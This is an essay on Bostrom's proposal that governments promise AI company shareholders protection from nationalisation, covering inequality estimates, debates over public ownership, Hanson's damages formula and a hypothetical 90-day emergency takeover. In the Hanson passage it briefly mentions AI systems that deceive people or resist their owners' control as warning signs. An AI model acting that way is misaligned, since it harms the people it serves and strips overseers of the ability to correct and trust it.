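A government that could make its promise believable would still have to decide whether to make it. It might later need the powers it had given up, for example to deal with a dangerous model or to share out profits that had gone to a few investors. Bostrom thinks it should give them up anyway, mainly because he expects a nationalised AI project to be worse.

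### The case for the promise

If the United States nationalised its AI companies, foreign shareholders would lose their claim on the profits and any influence their shares gave them. Under the OGI model they could keep both. People too poor to buy shares might still benefit through a charity or a sovereign wealth fund, though Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence.

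Shared ownership could also make rival states less desperate. If it became clear that racing to build AGI was likely to end in disaster, a state with shares in the leading company could stop its own project and still profit if the company succeeded. A state without shares would give up everything by stopping. Bostrom thinks this difference might persuade a state to stop in such extreme circumstances. There is little sign so far that owning shares has this effect. The United Arab Emirates owns shares in three leading American developers through MGX and is still building its own AI industry.

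For Americans, the best argument for giving up these powers is probably that nationalising AGI would concentrate power inside their own country. When a private company develops AGI under government regulation, either of them can block a dangerous use, whereas a government that owns the project needs nobody else's agreement. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until President Roosevelt died. Such secrecy would be more dangerous with AI that could do the work of soldiers, police and intelligence analysts, because a leader attempting a coup would need far fewer people to cooperate.

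A company can refuse the government, as Anthropic did when it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance. Officials running a government laboratory would have found it much harder to refuse. But the government then blacklisted Anthropic, and keeping the company separate from the government is no protection when both want the same thing.

Bostrom considers whether the promise is needed, since AI might make humanity so rich that a tiny share of the gains, or a small gift from one generous billionaire, would meet anyone's ordinary needs. He replies that this may never happen, and that a state deciding today whether to race would find shares more reassuring than the hope of future generosity.

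### How unequal a national project would be

A project owned by the United States would exclude about 95.8 percent of the world's population and, by Bostrom's figures, 74 percent of the world's economic output, or 85 percent after adjusting for differences in prices.

He then compares the two models using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. To calculate it, economists line people up from poorest to richest and plot a curve showing how much of the total each poorer fraction owns. If B is the area under the curve, then

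G = 1 − 2B

For the national project, Bostrom assumes that all Americans, who are 4.2 percent of the world's population, have equal stakes and nobody else has any. This gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.96. For the OGI model, he uses worldwide share ownership and estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. The national project therefore looks more unequal by this measure.

Bostrom's estimate for share ownership is rough. He starts from the coefficient for all wealth, about 0.89, and raises it slightly because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. The true figure could easily be higher. If a fraction q of people own no shares, and the coefficient among those who do is g, the overall coefficient is q + (1 − q)g. For example, if a fifth of the world's people own shares, directly or through a pension, and the coefficient among them is 0.8, the overall coefficient is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 =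 0.96, the same as for the national project.

Even on Bostrom's figures, a national project could close the gap by giving away a small part of its gains. If it split a fraction t of them equally among everyone in the world, its coefficient would fall to 0.958 × (1 − t).

| Arrangement | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| National project with equal stakes for all Americans | 0.96 |
| The same project, giving 5% of its gains equally to everyone in the world | 0.91 |
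| Worldwide share ownership, Bostrom's estimate | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| Worldwide share ownership, if a fifth of people own shares and g = 0.8 | 0.96 |

A US government might never give away that 5 percent. Bostrom adds that private AI companies and their shareholders would pay tax in many countries, which would spread the gains more widely than the coefficient shows. But the comparison does not establish that private ownership would be more equal.

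It also leaves out who gains. A national project that shared its profits equally among Americans would give something to an American cleaner who owns no shares and nothing to a German nurse whose pension fund owns some. The OGI model would do the reverse, and only the cleaner can vote in American elections. The coefficient for share ownership also doesn't measure influence, since shareholders like Anthropic's have little say however many shares they own. But a few officials would probably control a national project, even if Americans shared its profits equally.

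### The argument over public ownership

Many supporters of public ownership worry most about Americans who would gain nothing from private AI. Senator Bernie Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the public should own half of each large company because the companies built their models from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that his proposed fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. His argument supports sharing the money with the whole world, since the material came from all of humanity, but only people in the United States would receive payments.

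A tax on profits could raise the same money without transferring any shares, although a strict ceiling on the tax might keep it from raising enough. The payments would cost about $350 billion a year. If the government had promised to tax AI profits at no more than 15 percentage points above the ordinary rate, as suggested earlier, AI companies would need about $2.3 trillion in annual profits for the extra tax to cover that. Voters who had lost their jobs to AI could fairly object to a promise that ruled out a higher tax.

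The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to go much further than Sanders. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (30 October 2026), he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. He noted that a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies. Neither part of this plan would work under current law, because the Takings Clause requires the government to compensate owners and the act no longer lets it requisition property.

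Security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make a narrower case for nationalisation in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They propose that if the companies fail financially, the government should turn their research into national laboratories and run their data centres like public utilities, without rescuing the investors. This plan conflicts much less with a promise to foreign owners, because shares in a bankrupt company would be worth little or nothing anyway.

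David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, opposes nationalisation because he fears how the government would use the technology. According to Ma, he warned that a central government AI could rewrite history, monitor Americans and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Huddleston and DeHaven of the Cato Institute also worry about privacy, because officials might use a public stake to obtain user data they could not otherwise get. They also doubt that the government can pick the winning companies so early, citing headlines that declared Yahoo the winner in web search.

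The free-market R Street Institute argues from European experience that even a minority stake leads to political interference. In 2015 the French government temporarily raised its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15 to almost 20 percent to defeat the board's plan to keep one vote per share. When production of the Airbus A380 fell two years behind schedule in 2006, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country's workers would lose their jobs. These cases show that governments use their votes for political ends, but they do not show that state ownership always fails. The institute concedes that Airbus successfully challenged Boeing.

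Someone can oppose nationalisation without supporting a binding promise against it. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation, which a limited promise could also allow. But its arguments against state ownership concern competition and free speech, and they would be just as strong if AI companies had no foreign owners.

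The political trend is towards more public ownership. In June 2026 Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, said momentum was with those wanting to nationalise the leading AI developers (Fortune, 2026). By November, the Trump administration had announced nearly 50 deals involving ownership stakes and related financing, worth more than $30 billion (Harder, 2026, *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook*). Democrats, who did well in that month's midterm elections, disagree about whether to continue the policy. Former energy secretary Jennifer Granholm can imagine the government taking "a little bit of an ownership slice", but Representative Sean Casten considers stakes in listed companies very dangerous because a later president might be unable to sell them without crashing the share price.

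Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests a compromise in which a separate public fund could own a small stake with few or no votes, and the company would get no protection from lawsuits, competition law or safety rules in return. This would be compatible with all three of Bostrom's promises if the government paid the market price. It might make the promises easier to keep, because the public would already be sharing in the profits.

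### Rewarding people who increased the danger

A promise to protect AI shareholders would also protect people who became rich by building a technology that might kill everyone. Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose "b-money" proposal anticipated Bitcoin, raised this objection soon after Bostrom published his paper. Dai had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid adding to the risk of human extinction. Without dilution, $10,000 invested at that valuation would have been worth $15 million when Anthropic listed. Dai found it hard to accept a plan that would legitimise such gains, or give founders and early investors extra influence over the future.

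Bostrom replied that people had invested their time and money under the existing rules, so there should be a presumption against confiscating what they earned. He said anyone who thought they had behaved badly could praise them less. Governments could still raise taxes on the very rich, he added, perhaps by 10 percentage points on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. Anthropic's founders would probably not owe that tax, since the whole company was worth only about $1.5 trillion when it listed. But he gave the tax as an example and ruled out only rates approaching 100 percent.

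Seizing the companies would be a poor way to answer Dai's objection, because it would often punish the wrong people. Someone who bought Anthropic shares for $83 in November 2026 paid a price that already included the early investors' gains, while an early investor who had sold all their shares by then would lose nothing. A capital gains tax would be fairer, since it depends on how much each owner has made.

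The economist Robin Hanson has proposed making AI companies pay more for the harm they cause when their systems behave in especially worrying ways. He would set damages at

D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed minimum and F is a multiplier greater than 1. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, such as an AI that deceived people or resisted its owners' control. If H were $1 billion, M $100 million, F 2 and N 3, the company would owe $8.8 billion. This targets dangerous conduct directly, though only after something has gone wrong, so companies might also need insurance against damages they could not afford. A promise to investors should say plainly that it does not limit such damages.

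### Emergencies and foreign influence

In a real emergency, a government might break an absolute promise. A former employee of a leading AI company, writing as jhallard (2026) in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, assumes that a government can rewrite the law or invoke emergency powers when the stakes are high enough. If so, investors would be safer with a promise that allowed temporary control under strict conditions than with one the government would ignore. The government may also need to act faster than it can write regulations. Bostrom compares rapid AI development to a military campaign, which commanders cannot run by issuing regulatory codes, and suggests placing government representatives inside the companies in advance. That would make a takeover less likely to be needed.

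The conditions would have to exclude ordinary disputes such as the Pentagon's with Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, says that whether Hegseth could use the act against the company depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the act's ambiguities could favour either side. An emergency power that vague would let officials call any disagreement an emergency.

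Rival states could also misuse their shares. If China bought 20 percent of Anthropic's Class A shares, it would have about 10 percent of the general vote, which the founders would still control. Ordinary shareholders have no right to see model weights or research, and the government could still vet staff and CFIUS could review investors who sought more access. A harder problem is that a large investor could threaten to sell all its shares at once and crash the price. The promise could limit how quickly the largest investors may sell, though this would make their shares somewhat less valuable.

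Foreign owners might get better protection than American ones, particularly if only foreigners had a contract entitling them to damages. The simplest remedy is to give every shareholder the same contract. A ban on forced sales would still benefit only foreigners in practice, but only they face that risk.

### Whether protecting investors deters regulation

A government that has to compensate investors may hesitate to regulate them. In 2009 Vattenfall, a power company owned by the Swedish state, claimed €1.4 billion from Germany over environmental limits on a coal-fired power station in Hamburg. The city relaxed the limits as part of a settlement. In 2013 New Zealand announced that it would require plain cigarette packets, but said it would wait for the outcome of legal challenges to Australia's similar law. Its parliament did not pass the measure until September 2016.

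Other governments went ahead. Ireland and Britain passed plain packaging laws in March 2015, while Philip Morris's arbitration claim against Australia was pending. Germany kept closing its nuclear power stations despite another claim by Vattenfall, and in 2021 agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion. These cases show that the threat of a claim can weaken or delay a rule, but they don't show how often this happens. Ministers rarely announce that they dropped a plan for fear of a lawsuit, and a government that delays may have other reasons.

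Public ownership can discourage regulation too. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that a government with shares in AI companies would have a reason to remove rules and suppress competition. R Street says that Deutsche Telekom, in which the German state kept a large stake, lobbied for rules that protected its old copper network, and that Germany fell behind other European countries in broadband. Nationalising AI companies would not free the government from the conflict between safety and profit. A promise to investors can at least reduce the conflict by stating that the government owes them no compensation for safety rules that apply equally to every developer.

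### A limited promise

The table sets out a promise designed to meet these objections. It would apply to American and foreign shareholders alike, and a contract would back it, so a government that broke it would owe damages.

| Subject | What the government could still do | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Raise taxes on all large companies, and tax AI profits up to a published ceiling | Taxes above the ceiling, taxes payable in shares and higher taxes on foreign owners |
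| Safety | Stop any model that fails a test applied to every developer | Restrictions on one company without evidence that a court can examine |
| Emergencies | Run a company for up to 90 days | Keeping the company, its shares or copies of its models afterwards |
| Foreign owners | Suspend votes and access to information, and order a sale for proven espionage or in a war with the owner's country | All other forced sales |
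| Bankruptcy | Bid for a failed company on the same terms as anyone else | Driving a company into bankruptcy to buy it cheaply |

The tax ceiling should rise automatically if AI replaces workers, so that voters would not have to choose between poverty and breaking the promise. Suppose the ceiling starts at 36 percent and rises one percentage point for each point that workers' share of national income falls below 55 percent. If that share fell to 40 percent, the ceiling would rise to 51 percent. Investors would know the rule before they invested.

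The emergency power needs a high threshold. Ackerman describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. He objects that this would allow smaller disasters. That threshold may well be too high for blocking a model, but it is more reasonable for taking over a company. The government should also have to show that an order to stop the model would not be enough, perhaps because the managers had ignored one.

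### A takeover for 90 days

Suppose government testers find that a new model can guide untrained people through making a dangerous virus. The company is worth $1.5 trillion, and GIC owns 1 percent of it. The government orders the company to withdraw the model, but the managers keep it running for some customers. The president then signs an emergency order, and officials take control that afternoon. Within a week, a judge who can see the classified evidence has to confirm that the threshold was met.

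For the next 90 days, the officials can shut down the model and secure its weights, but they cannot use the model for other government work or make any shareholder sell. The owners then get the company back. The government does not need to keep control of the company if the model is still dangerous, because the ordinary safety rules let it keep the model switched off.

An independent panel then decides what the government owes. The government and the shareholders could each choose one member, and those two could choose the third. The panel should compare what the company earned under government control with what it would have earned under an ordinary safety order. It should not charge the government for losses from withdrawing the model, because the company would have had to withdraw it anyway.

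| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Normal profit over 90 days | $2 billion |
| Profit if the company had only withdrawn the model | $1.2 billion |
| Actual profit under government control | $0.2 billion |
| Compensation for lost profit | $1 billion |
| Compensation for lasting damage, such as researchers who resigned because of the takeover | $5 billion |
| Total | $6 billion |

The government would pay the company, so GIC's share of the benefit would be worth about $60 million, and an American with the same holding would gain as much. The panel should assess lasting damage about a year after the owners regain control. If it used the share price during the takeover instead, a temporary 20 percent fall would produce a $300 billion bill, and a government facing that might wait too long to act.

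A $6 billion bill is much less likely to deter a necessary takeover. If the model could cause $1 trillion of damage, taking control would be worth the cost whenever it reduced the chance of that disaster by more than 0.6 percentage points. A government with only a vague suspicion would have reason to investigate first. If the judge found the officials had no reasonable grounds, the company should also recover the $0.8 billion it lost by withdrawing the model.

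The rule against keeping copies would be the hardest part to enforce. Officials could copy the weights on the first day and deny it, and 90 days might be long enough for a very capable model to give the United States a lasting military advantage. Inspectors chosen by the foreign shareholders could watch the servers and record who had access to the weights, but they could not prove that no copy existed. GIC might accept that risk, since it would get its company back along with the compensation. China would have much more reason to worry, and might keep building its own AI however carefully the United States worded the promise.
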